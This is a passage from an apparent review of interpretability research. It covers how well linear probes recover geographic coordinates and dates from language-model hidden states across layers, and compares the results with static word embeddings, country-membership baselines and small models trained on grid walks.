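| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 / 0.746 | 0.806 / 0.808 | 0.885 / 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 / 0.467 | 0.645 / 0.656 | 0.746 / 0.739 |

New York City has by far the lowest scores, probably because few texts mention a particular school or housing block. Even there, the 70B model's R² is more than 1.5 times the 7B model's.

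The nonlinear probe did better in 9 of the 18 comparisons, but never by more than 0.02. Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can recover them. However, they compared the probes only at 60% depth, so they would not have detected it if coordinates changed in the last few layers into a form that a linear probe cannot read.

These scores are much higher than An and colleagues' best R² of 0.457 for positions described in prompts. Some of the difference may come from the amount of data. An and colleagues had fewer training items than entries in each hidden state. Gurnee and Tegmark had 20,000 to 40,000 names per dataset and 4,096 to 8,192 entries per hidden state, so their probes had less room to overfit. Their test sets were also far larger than 200 items, so small differences between layers are more reliable.

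### How long does the plateau last?

Gurnee and Tegmark chose the 60% depth in the table for reporting results. They do not call it the best layer, so R² may peak at a different depth. Their maps of the world and the United States come from a similar depth, layer 50 of 80 in Llama-2-70B.

Two papers that cite the result place it at opposite ends of the model. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the coordinates "in the early layers", where R² is still rising. Decoupes and Guille (2026), in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, describe a linear representation in the last layer and use this to justify probing only that layer. A summary in Sebastian Ruder's newsletter, *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, is closer to the original, reporting that accuracy is highest from the middle layer to the last.

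Gurnee and Tegmark plot R² for every layer but give numerical values only at 60% depth. They call the pattern fairly consistent across the six datasets. That description is compatible with a slight dip at the end of some curves, but hardly with a steep fall like the one An and colleagues reported.

A rerun in *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) gives a better idea of how flat the curves are for world places and historical figures in Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, which both have 32 layers. Barenholtz set aside a fifth of the training names, chose the layer whose probe predicted them best, refitted the probe on all the training names, and scored it once on the test names. Choosing the layer without using the test names keeps the choice from inflating the score.

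For some other tests, Barenholtz used layer 19, to match the 60% in the original study. This allows a comparison between two points on the plateau:

| Model and variable | R² at layer 19 (59%) | Chosen layer | R² at the chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, latitude / longitude | 0.89 / 0.89 | 24 (75%) | 0.88 / 0.88 |
| Llama-2-7B, year of death | 0.78 | 24 (75%) | 0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8B, latitude / longitude | 0.75 / 0.79 | 24 (75%) | 0.76 / 0.79 |
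| Pythia-2.8B, year of death | 0.68 | 28 (88%) | 0.70 |

The two columns of scores come from different splits of the names into training and test sets, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. Within that margin, the scores are flat from layer 19 to layer 24, and Pythia's scores for dates stay flat to layer 28. Dates therefore remain readable until at least as late a layer as places do.

The evidence is less clear for the last quarter of Llama-2-7B. Barenholtz chose layer 24, which means that none of the later layers Barenholtz tested did better on the held-out names. Layers 28 and 32 could have done almost as well or much worse, because Barenholtz gives no separate scores for them.

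Layer 24 is also at nearly the same relative depth as the best layers for positions described in prompts, which were 68% to 81% of the way up in the instruction-tuned models. The layer where R² peaks therefore does little to distinguish the two kinds of position. How far R² falls after the peak is a more useful comparison.

The curves also start well above zero. At layer 0, where the hidden state is just the embedding of the name's last token, Barenholtz's probes reached an R² of about 0.5 for coordinates and 0.3 for year of death. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) got an R² of 0.61 for world places from the spelling of their names alone, using counts of two- to four-character sequences. Only the rise above such starting points can reflect anything the layers add.

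A probe can also have a high R² for dates and still make large errors. For year of death, the probe on Llama-2-7B had an R² of 0.78, but half of its predictions were off by more than 95 years. The figures' lifetimes span almost three thousand years, so a probe can get a high R² by getting the century roughly right. For headlines, the probe on Llama-2-70B had a lower R² of 0.746, but if the headlines are spread evenly over the eleven years, its root-mean-square error was only about 1.6 years.

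### Does it help to ask for the location?

Gurnee and Tegmark repeated their probing with different text before each name, because a bare name would be a poor test if models worked out coordinates only when asked. Asking for the latitude and longitude, or mentioning that a place was in the United States or in New York City, made little or no difference. The models seem to retrieve the location whenever they process the name.

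Adding ten random tokens before each name lowered R² considerably, which surprised Gurnee and Tegmark. Writing the names in capitals also lowered it, though less. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that capitals interfere with an early step in which the model combines the fragments of a name into a single entity.

Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the dates of headlines better when they added a full stop to each one and probed that instead of the last word. This was the only change that clearly helped. The full stop comes after the whole headline, and the model may store a summary of the sentence there. The choice of token can therefore change the score even when the model, layer and variable stay the same.

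Decoupes and Guille found that a linear regression on final-layer hidden states predicted a city's location consistently better when the prompt asked where the city was than when it contained only the name. Asking for coordinates generally worked best. They tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on the 1,000 most populous municipalities in France. For each model, they fitted the regression on 100 municipalities and tested it on the other 900.

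The disagreement has at least two possible explanations. Decoupes and Guille looked only at the final layer, where the wording of the prompt may matter more. Their questions also contained the words "the city of", which make clear that "Nice" or "Tours" is a place. Place names are often ambiguous. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, count 77 places called San Lorenzo in Italy alone, and the name can also refer to a person. They therefore added the province to each Italian name. Separating the two explanations would require adding "the city of" without asking a question, and comparing the final layer with a middle one.

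### The last layers of other models

Decoupes and Guille also show that coordinates can still be read from the final layer of many models. Among models stored at 16-bit precision, predictions from that layer tended to improve with size up to 32 billion parameters. Neither size nor the wording of the prompt would have had such an effect if the final layer contained no geographic information. But they didn't probe an earlier layer, so we can't tell how much information the models had lost by the final one.

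In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) fitted a probe at every layer. They used GPT-Neo, a next-token predictor with 1.3 billion parameters, and DeBERTa-v2, a relative of BERT with 1.5 billion. In DeBERTa-v2, the linear probe's error was lower in later layers and stabilised around layer 12. Their plot ends at layer 24, which is halfway through the model if they used the standard 48-layer model of that size. They report a similar trend for GPT-Neo, which has 24 layers, and its maps from layer 12 and the last layer look much alike.

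Chen and colleagues also trained probes to minimise distance over the Earth's surface, because the usual squared error treats longitudes of 180° east and 180° west as far apart, although they are the same line. This produced more realistic maps but did not change how the error varied with depth.

However, several choices in this experiment make a late decline less likely. Each prompt had the form "The latitude and longitude of Tokyo is", so GPT-Neo's next token should have been the start of a coordinate. Chen and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in the prompt, including the last one, where the model needed the location to predict the coordinate. They also added the administrative district to each city name, as in "London, Ontario", which partly reveals the location. The plateau might look different if the prompt were only a city name.

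Unlike Gurnee and Tegmark, they found that nonlinear probes consistently beat linear ones, especially for GPT-Neo. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) found that a linear probe could recover coordinates from the last hidden states of models that had learned about places from descriptions of their surroundings, but that a nonlinear probe was again more accurate. In some models, a linear probe's score at the last layer may therefore understate how much location information remains.

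The most recent layer-by-layer results are from *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They used nonlinear probes to predict the locations of Airbnb properties from listing descriptions such as "Five-minute walk from the beach". They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B before and after training them to describe a location given its coordinates. The additional training reduced the probes' errors. When the location was given as a continuous vector during this training instead of as written coordinates, the errors were similar and often lower, particularly in intermediate and later layers.

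This comparison is between training methods, so it does not settle whether the location fades before the output. It covers only five layers per model, and its nonlinear probes might find coordinates that a linear probe would miss. The descriptions also fall between a bare name and a layout described in a prompt. To locate a property "one mile from Venice", the model has to recall where that neighbourhood is and account for the distance.

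### Recalling a place and working out a position

The two kinds of curve probably differ partly because the models perform different computations. To locate the Caspian Sea, a model only has to recognise the name and retrieve a fact. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier research on factual recall, which found that feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers supply information about a subject, typically at the last token of its name. This fits the rise in R² over the first half of the layers. Once the fact is in the residual stream, it persists unless a later layer cancels it, so we would expect a plateau.

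In An and colleagues' relations task, the arrangement of the objects changes from one prompt to the next, so the model can't retrieve it as a stored fact and has to combine facts from several sentences. Some steps in combining them depend on earlier steps, so it makes sense that the result becomes readable only in later layers.

Whether location information fades before the output may depend as much on which token is probed as on the computation. Gurnee and Tegmark argue that training favours a representation of a place name that suits any possible continuation, because the model processes the name without access to the text that follows. Later tokens can use that representation only through attention, so it is useful to keep the location available at the name's token across many layers.

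The prompts used by An and colleagues end with "The answer is", and the model should then give only a single letter. They do not specify which token they probed, but if it was the last one, they were reading a hidden state used mainly to select that letter. The same model might show a plateau at a place name's token and a fall at the token before an answer, even if it treated recalled and inferred positions alike.

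Attention cannot explain why coordinates would survive in the last layer, since no later layer reads from it. The hidden state of a name there serves only to predict the next token, but that token often depends on geography. A writer may follow "Los Angeles" with "California", and the name of a smaller town with its state or country. Knowing a place's region helps with these predictions, but knowing its exact coordinates doesn't.

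When the text calls for coordinates, the location has to reach the output in some form. Decoupes and Guille also asked their models to write out the latitude and longitude of each French municipality. The most accurate model, the base version of Mistral-Small-24B, was off by 87 kilometres on average. Information about the location must have been available where the model produced the digits, several tokens after the municipality's name.

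Differences in training might also contribute. Gurnee and Tegmark tested base models, while An and colleagues plotted the late decline in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. Decoupes and Guille found that final-layer predictions were worse for instruction-tuned Llama models than for the base versions. They suggest that instruction tuning either makes the representation less linear or leaves less geographic information in it. A third possibility is that it affects only the last layers.

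But the explanation does not fit Qwen. Decoupes and Guille found no significant difference between its base and instruction-tuned versions, even though they probed the final layer, where a decline should be most visible. If instruction tuning caused the fall in An and colleagues' curve, it would have to affect described positions but not the coordinates of French towns.

A position that the model has to infer does not necessarily fade either. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) probed a 12-layer model trained on walks through small grids, where a square's coordinates can be inferred only from the moves in the prompt. R² levelled off around layer 7 and reached its maximum of 0.93 at layer 8. This result and the word grid that Park and colleagues found in the last layer of several models make it unlikely that the difference between recall and inference is the whole explanation.

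## How much of the rise across layers is geography, and how much is word association?

Much of the rise in R² for real-world coordinates comes from working out which country a place is in. A probe can already reach an R² of 0.5 to 0.6 without any transformer layers, using vectors that only record which words tend to occur together. By layer 24 of Llama-2-7B, the probe's R² reaches 0.88, but predicting from each place's country alone would give 0.96. The layers also add some spatial order within countries, though this barely affects R².

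### A high score without a map

Texts about places in the same country tend to mention the same language, currency, institutions and neighbouring places, so a model could give those places similar vectors without representing where any of them is. Marcus raised this objection to Gurnee and Tegmark's results in *Muddles about Models*. Dallas and Austin often appear in sentences about Texas, and Chicago and Milwaukee in sentences about the Great Lakes, a pattern that can be found without a large language model.

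Gurnee and Tegmark had described the problem more exactly in their paper. Suppose the hidden state has a separate direction for each country, active only for places in that country. A linear probe can weight each direction by the country's average longitude, and it then predicts that longitude for every place in the country. The model would represent only which country each place is in, and the positions would come from the probe's weights, which the researchers fitted to the true coordinates.

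A small example shows how well such a probe can score. Three imaginary countries, each with three cities, lie along a west–east line. One probe predicts the country's average longitude for every city. Another reverses the order of the cities within every country.

| Country | True longitudes | Country average | Squared error | Reversed order | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0°, 10°, 20° | 10°, 10°, 10° | 200 | 20°, 10°, 0° | 800 |
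| B | 50°, 60°, 70° | 60°, 60°, 60° | 200 | 70°, 60°, 50° | 800 |
| C | 100°, 110°, 120° | 110°, 110°, 110° | 200 | 120°, 110°, 100° | 800 |
| Sum | | | 600 | | 2,400 |
| R² | | | 1 − 600/15,600 = 0.96 | | 1 − 2,400/15,600 = 0.85 |

The first probe can't distinguish between cities in the same country, and the second gets the directions between them wrong, but both score well because the countries are far apart compared with their widths. The real data have the same structure. Barenholtz calculated that differences between countries account for 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% in longitude among Gurnee and Tegmark's world places.

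Country membership might also explain why, as Marcus noted, the published map puts dozens of cities in the Atlantic Ocean. If a name resembles American places about as much as British ones, a weighted sum of the two memberships gives a location in the middle of the ocean. But a noisy map could produce the same error.

### What word vectors already contain

A static embedding is a fixed vector for a word, learned from the words that occur near it. Barenholtz used three standard sets of these embeddings, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, and represented each place by the average of the vectors for the words in its name. Barenholtz used the same names, train-test split and type of probe as the original study. R², averaged over latitude and longitude, was 0.50 for GloVe, 0.56 for Word2Vec and 0.59 for fastText.

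*Do LMs Represent Space and Time?* had already recommended comparing the Llama-2 results with a baseline of older embeddings, and Liétard and colleagues had included Word2Vec in their comparison. Their results fit the country explanation. The average cosine similarity between Word2Vec vectors (1 means they point in the same direction) was 0.51 for cities in the same country and 0.24 for cities in different countries.

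The table compares static embeddings with Llama-2-7B on the 6,690 test places and 7,316 test figures that have a GloVe vector. The last row shows the score from always predicting the average for each place's true country or each figure's true century.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0, last token | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.31 |
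| Llama-2-7B, layer 0, average of all tokens | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24, last token | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.78 |
| True country or century | 0.96 / 0.97 | 1.00 |

For places, the layer-wise curve starts at about the level of the static embeddings. The last token of a name is only a fragment, and attention bringing in the other tokens explains only part of the rise. When Barenholtz averaged the input embeddings of all the tokens in each name, R² rose only to 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. The remaining gains of 0.35 and 0.28 come from processing the tokens in context.

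The fragments matter more for dates, where averaging them raises R² from 0.31 to 0.52, almost half of the total rise to 0.78. That makes sense for people's names, since a first name or a "de" in the middle can be a clue to the century.

### Knowing which place the name means

Some of the rise across layers probably comes from identifying which place a name refers to. An average of word vectors can't distinguish two towns called San Lorenzo, and it represents "New York" as a mixture of "new" and "York". To see how much this matters, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a static vector for each Wikipedia article as well as for each word. An article's vector comes from the words around links to it and from the articles it is linked with, so it belongs to one place or person.

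| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

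Identifying the place raises R² by 0.18 for latitude and 0.13 for longitude, with the same training text and no processing of context. For year of death, static vectors do as well as Llama-2-7B, within the margin of error, once the person is identified. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observed identification across layers in a related case. "May" can be a month or a verb, and when the prompt made clear it was a month, the hidden states of the twelve months formed a clearer circle as they passed through the model.

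Static vectors compare less well with language models on kilometre error than on R². Article vectors and Pythia-2.8B have nearly the same R², but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, while the median ignores their size, so Pythia must put most places much closer to their true locations and a few extremely far away. Llama-2-7B's median error is 758 km, less than a third of the 2,448 km for article vectors, although the difference in R² looks modest.

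The comparison also favours the article vectors because Barenholtz supplied the correct article for each name, whereas a transformer has to infer which place is meant from the name alone. The vectors were trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names. Barenholtz therefore treats them as an existence proof that word associations are enough for most of the probe's performance once the place has been identified. They don't show that a transformer gets its score in the same way.

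The baseline averages word vectors, which ignores word order and gives each word one meaning, so it probably understates how much word associations could explain. Barenholtz used only two of the six original datasets and tested no transformer larger than Llama-2-7B, and larger models may contain finer detail.

### Is there any order within a country?

A model with an internal map should place Milan north of Rome, not just place both in Italy. Barenholtz measured this ordering within countries by subtracting each country's average from the predicted and true coordinates, then correlating what was left. In Llama-2-7B, the correlation rose from 0.10 at layer 0 to 0.35 at layer 24 for latitude, and from 0.05 to 0.23 for longitude. The ordering within countries therefore improves with depth but remains weak. Barenholtz concludes that most of the transformer's advantage over static embeddings comes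 from sorting places into the right country.

But a blurred map would also do badly here, because most countries are small compared with the errors. If a probe's random errors are equally large everywhere, the correlation within groups should be about

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{w R^2}{w R^2 + 1 - R^2}}$$

where $w$ is the share of the variance that lies within groups. It is 0.04 for latitude within countries, 0.03 for longitude, and only 0.004 for year of death within centuries. The table compares the correlation that this formula predicts with the one that Barenholtz measured.

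| Representation | Latitude: blurred map / measured | Longitude: blurred map / measured | Year of death: blurred timeline / measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.19 / 0.06 | 0.18 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.34 / 0.20 | 0.32 / 0.12 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.42 / 0.23 | 0.12 / 0.12 |

The measured correlations for places are clearly lower than a blurred map would give, which supports Barenholtz's conclusion, but those for dates are what a blurred timeline would give. A probe with a typical error of about a century can't put people in order within a century, even if the model represents time as a continuous line, so the weak order within centuries is not evidence that the model only sorts people into centuries.

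Barenholtz also removed from the hidden states everything a linear function of country membership could predict. This took out about a fifth to a quarter of their variance, and R² for coordinates fell to 0.01 or less. But even a model that stored exact coordinates could reach an R² of only about 0.04 after this step, because subtracting each country's average removes 96% or 97% of the variance in the coordinates themselves.

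A new probe, fitted to what remained after the removal, ordered places within countries much better than the original probe did, with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude in Llama-2-7B. The original probe was fitted to minimise squared error over the whole world. Order within countries hardly affects that error, so giving that information more weight would have improved the fit very little. Llama-2-7B therefore represents more local geography than the original probe showed.

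Static embeddings contain some of this local order, but apparently not most of it. When Barenholtz also removed whatever static vectors could predict beyond country membership, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance at random left them at 0.54 and 0.52. The remaining order could still come from membership in smaller regions, such as states and provinces, or from associations that a 300-dimensional word vector is too crude to capture.

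Two other results suggest that models can identify a place's country more easily than its exact location. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) found that probes tended to locate places better in countries whose names occur more often in the training text. The correlation was mild, and population made no difference. The probes generally did best on the last layer, which is more evidence that coordinates need not fade before the output. In *GPSBench* (2026), models given coordinates identified the correct country 59% to 97% of the time but the correct city only 1% to 23%. There are far more cities than countries, though, so a gap would be expected even from a model that represents locations fairly well.

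### Leaving out whole countries and periods

If a model had only a separate direction for each country, a probe trained without places in Norway would have no useful weight for Norway. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore tested the objection by leaving out one country at a time for the world dataset, one state at a time for the United States, one century at a time for historical figures, and similar blocks for the other datasets. In a separate test, they left out one kind of entity at a time, such as natural places.

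The score for each entity's prediction is its proximity error, the share of other entities whose predicted positions are closer to that entity's true position than its own prediction is. Zero is perfect, and random guessing gives 0.5. The results are for Llama-2-70B.

| Dataset | Block | Block in training data | Block left out | Kind of entity in training data | Kind left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
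| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

The error for world places more than doubles when their country is left out of the probe's training data, but it stays far below 0.5. When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions, places in the omitted countries appeared in roughly the right direction from the centre of the map but not in the right location. They take this as weak evidence that the model represents relative position and that the probe memorises how to convert it to latitude and longitude.

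They caution that memberships could be nested and need not follow national borders. For example, a direction for Scandinavia would put Norway near Sweden and Denmark even if the probe had not been trained on any Norwegian towns. A hierarchy of regions can therefore explain the result, even though separate country directions can't.

The tests with missing kinds of entity check whether the model has one latitude direction for cities and another for lakes. The small increases for places make that unlikely. The tests don't address the country objection, because a lake and a city in Finland would share the same country membership.

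Barenholtz ran a harder test by leaving whole continents out of the probe's training data, and no representation passed. R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude with Llama-2-7B, and −0.03 and −0.68 with article vectors, all worse than predicting the average. This rules out a map that a linear probe can read correctly on a continent missing from its training data, but not every kind of map. Without the Americas, for example, almost all the training places lie further east than the places to be predicted, so the probe has to extrapolate far beyond the longitudes it was fitted on. Half of its longitude errors for the Americas were larger than 152°.

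Dates allow a fairer test because a missing period can have training examples from both before and after it. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five equal groups by year of death and left out one group at a time. For the three middle groups, Llama-2-7B's median errors were 133, 108 and 97 years, close to the 101 years when no group was left out. For the earliest and latest groups, which again require extrapolation, the median errors were 509 and 337 years.

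GloVe also filled the gap, with median errors of 174, 156 and 183 years, compared with its usual 174. A set of unrelated century directions could not do this, so word associations evidently change gradually from one period to the next. A smooth timeline therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned anything beyond those associations.

### When associations form a map

Karkada and colleagues explain mathematically how this gradual change can produce a map. Suppose that two place names appear together less often the further apart the places are, and that nothing else about their locations matters:

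$$P_{ij} = P_i\,P_j\,C(d_{ij})$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that names $i$ and $j$ occur near each other in a text, $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their overall frequencies, and $C$ depends only on the distance $d_{ij}$. Static embeddings compress the table of these associations into its strongest patterns. Under this assumption, the strongest patterns are long waves across the map, such as one that is high in the west and low in the east, and shorter waves add detail. A linear probe can approximate longitude or latitude with a weighted sum of these waves.

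Karkada and colleagues proved this for evenly spaced points and checked it on the 48 contiguous US states. The main patterns in word embeddings and in a language model resembled those predicted from distance alone. The states are all in the same country, so country membership can't explain the resemblance.

The pattern also doesn't depend on names appearing together. When the researchers deleted every co-occurrence of two months from Wikipedia's word statistics, the vectors for the months still formed a circle in the right order. This is because other words are seasonal too. For example, "ski" links December to January even when the two months don't appear near each other. The researchers suggest that the same holds for geography.

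Before transformers existed, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) found in *Language Encodes Geographical Information* that text partly reflects where cities lie within one country. They computed the similarity of 50 large US cities from the paragraphs of three newspapers, then arranged the cities in two dimensions to match those similarities. The two axes correlated with longitude at 0.29 to 0.61 and with latitude at 0.32 to 0.44, depending on the newspaper. These correlations are much higher than the 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe within countries, probably because all the cities were well known and the arrangement had to fit only US cities.

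Such an arrangement doesn't show which end is north, but word vectors contain some information about that too. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, compared the vectors of 25 European capitals with those of the words for the four compass points in eight languages. The difference between a capital's similarity to "North" and to "South" rose with its latitude, and the difference between "East" and "West" rose with its longitude. They didn't fit a probe to the coordinates, so the geometry couldn't have come from one. Latitude accounted for only 24% of the variance in the first difference, and longitude for 10% in the second.

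Geography and word association are not strict alternatives, because distance influences which names occur together, and a model that learns those associations well enough will acquire at least a rough map. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model represents a place as a combination of nearby reference points at several scales, which is close to a hierarchy of memberships. Barenholtz claims only that accurate probes on held-out places don't show that language models have a world model, not that they lack one.

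### What the curve leaves out

A rising curve for geography is good evidence that the layers compute something from the whole place name. In Llama-2-7B, the rise is far too large to come from collecting the fragments of names, so the model must at least be getting better at identifying the place and its country. But the curve could rise almost as high without any detail inside countries, so it isn't evidence that the model has a map with such detail. To test for that detail, researchers would have to plot the correlation within countries at every layer, next to the score for static vectors.

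The same plot would show whether information about location within countries declines in the late layers while overall R² stays on its plateau. Nearly all the variance in world coordinates lies between countries, so R² could stay almost level even if the last layers erased all differences between cities in the same country, such as Milan and Rome. Barenholtz gives the correlation within countries only for layers 0 and 24 of Llama-2-7B, so nobody has yet shown that this local detail reaches the output along with information about the country.

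## Where does the map sit in a model trained to navigate a grid or maze?

The layer where the map is easiest to read varies widely, even between models with the same number of layers. In a 12-layer model trained on random walks, a probe reads coordinates best at layer 8, and they seem to stay readable after that. In a 12-layer maze solver, the walls are easiest to read at layer 2 and become harder to read in later layers.

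Word associations raise a probe's score for real places, but researchers can avoid them in small models trained on a grid. They can give the squares meaningless names that change with every text, so "ab" may be a corner in one text and a central square in the next. They also know the true position at every step because they built the grid.

### Coordinates from random walks

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Spens and colleagues trained GPT-2 small (12 layers, 124 million parameters) on a million random walks of 120 steps, each on its own 4×4 grid. A walk reads like "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef WEST gh", where the two-letter names are random labels for the squares, or nodes. If "NORTH" comes next, the node after it must be "ab", which the model can only work out from the moves because the text never gives coordinates.

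The trained model got 98.3% of next steps right on 5×5 grids, which were larger than any in its training data. Its accuracy was 100% after two or three steps of a walk, fell to 71% after about eleven, and was above 96% beyond thirty. Early in a walk, the model favoured turning back, which is always a legal move. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that it starts with this rule of thumb and switches to a map once it has enough context, and that the dip in accuracy marks the switch.

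Linear probes on the hidden state at a node's name predicted its two coordinates with an R² of 0.15 at layer 1, rising to a maximum of 0.93 at layer 8, two thirds of the way up. The peak for described positions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is at almost the same relative depth. Probes for real places start higher, at about 0.5 before the first layer, so much more of the final score here must come from what the layers compute.

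The probe's weight vectors for the two coordinates have a cosine of −0.04, so they are about 92° apart. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that the model has a genuinely Cartesian coordinate system, but this is weak evidence because two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about ±0.036. The result only rules out a strong overlap between the two coordinates.

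### Sixteen nodes in nine groups

In layers 11 and 12, PCA shows the nodes grouped by their available moves and no longer arranged as a map. Each corner forms its own cluster, edge nodes cluster with those that share their moves, and the four central nodes form one cluster. The table shows the available moves for all 16 nodes.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
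| Row 3 (top) | E, S | E, S, W | E, S, W | S, W |
| Row 2 | N, E, S | N, E, S, W | N, E, S, W | N, S, W |
| Row 1 | N, E, S | N, E, S, W | N, E, S, W | N, S, W |
| Row 0 | N, E | N, E, W | N, E, W | N, W |

Nodes with the same entry form one group, for nine groups in all. The moves identify a corner exactly. "E, S, W" places a node in the top row but leaves open whether it is in column 1 or column 2. For a central node, neither the row nor the column is certain. This grouping suits the model's task at a node's name, because the next token is always a direction.

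The grouping discards surprisingly little of what R² measures. Let $W$ be 1 if the walker can go west and 0 if not, and define $E$ in the same way for east. A linear probe can then predict the column with

$$\hat{x} = 1.5 + 1.5\,W - 1.5\,E$$

This gives exactly 0 for the left column and 3 for the right one. For the eight nodes in columns 1 and 2, it gives 1.5, so each has a squared error of 0.25, and the total is 2. The true columns have a total squared deviation of 20 from their mean, so

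$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{2}{20} = 0.90$$

Rows work the same way. A hidden state that contained only the available moves would therefore give an R² of 0.90, or about 0.87 if inner nodes come up more often, as they do in a random walk. Country membership revealed the same weakness in the scores for real places. Baumgartner and colleagues report that R² plateaus and does not fall at layers 11 and 12, but we would expect roughly a plateau even if the model had discarded every difference within the nine groups.

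It also casts doubt on the peak. An R² of 0.93 corresponds to a typical error of 0.30 of a step, compared with 0.35 for a probe given only the available moves. The published PCA map at layer 7 doesn't settle the matter either, because it comes from 3×3 grids, where every node has a different set of available moves. Sorting nodes by available moves therefore gives the same nine groups as sorting them by location.

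The model must still distinguish the four central nodes somewhere, since it always named the right node when given a direction. A probe trained to tell them apart at each layer could show where. Larger grids would also help, because available moves alone would give an R² of only 0.58 on an 8×8 grid.

### Can the map survive when PCA loses it?

PCA shows only the largest differences between hidden states, and in the late layers exact position may not be among them. Suppose the late layers add information about available moves, and this information makes hidden states differ ten times as much as exact position does. Exact position then accounts for only about 1% of the variance, and a three-dimensional plot will show clusters of nodes with the same moves. A linear probe can still recover the position by giving large weights to the small differences. Baumgartner and colleagues write that grouping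 by moves replaces the coordinates, but their plot is equally compatible with a model that keeps the coordinates and adds the moves.

A much larger model contains both kinds of information at once. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) studied a 48-layer model that Vafa and colleagues had trained on random walks through Manhattan. Each walk lists an origin, a destination and a series of moves such as "N" or "SW", but not the intersections along the way, so the model has to infer its position from the moves.

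Beckmann and colleagues decoded that position with a linear probe and with nearest-centroid decoding, which averages the hidden states for each intersection and assigns a new hidden state to the closest average. Nearest-centroid accuracy peaked at 99.7% at layer 18, 38% of the way up, compared with 98.1% for the linear probe. In deeper layers, nearest-centroid accuracy declined while the linear probe stayed accurate, so whether position appears to fade in this model depends on the decoding method. Anything the later layers add can push a hidden state away from its intersection's average, but a linear probe can learn to ignore additions unrelated to position.

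The model's hidden states already grouped intersections by legal moves at layer 18. The 4,516 intersections have 104 different sets of legal moves. For 91% of the intersections, the average hidden state was more similar to the mean of its own group than to any other group's mean. Clusters of these averages matched legal moves about three times as well as they matched areas of the map. Nearest-centroid decoding was also best at identifying the exact intersection at this layer, so a model can group places by legal moves and still encode their exact locations.

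The legal moves were slightly easier to decode from deeper layers. A linear probe's F1 score, which penalises both missed and falsely predicted moves and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.989 at layer 18 to 0.999 at layer 28 and stayed there through layer 44.

### A fall within a single layer

In some tiny models, exact position becomes harder to read just before the output. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained transformers with one or two layers on random walks that must reach a fixed endpoint after 20 steps. The researchers computed the exact probability of every next step, and the trained models' predictions matched these probabilities.

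The first attention step computes the walker's position by averaging its past moves. Every move gets almost equal weight, and opposite moves contribute opposite vectors, so they cancel out. After right, right, up and left, for example, the "left" cancels one "right", and the average is (0.25, 0.25), the walker's position (1, 1) divided by the four steps taken.

Immediately after attention, linear probes predicted these averages and the logarithm of the number of steps with a held-out R² of 0.85 to 0.99. After the feed-forward block, R² dropped sharply, and the hidden states were closer to the next-step probabilities.

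The biggest drop occurred in a version where the researchers placed obstacles so that three positions, (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), had identical next-step probabilities. From each, the walker could only go up or down. The positions were still distinct after attention, even though telling them apart doesn't help predict the next step. This is a cleaner test than the 4×4 grid because it deliberately separates location from available moves. However, a drop in a linear probe's score doesn't show that the feed-forward block erased the position, and a one-layer model has no later layers where a plateau could appear.

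### Removing the past directions

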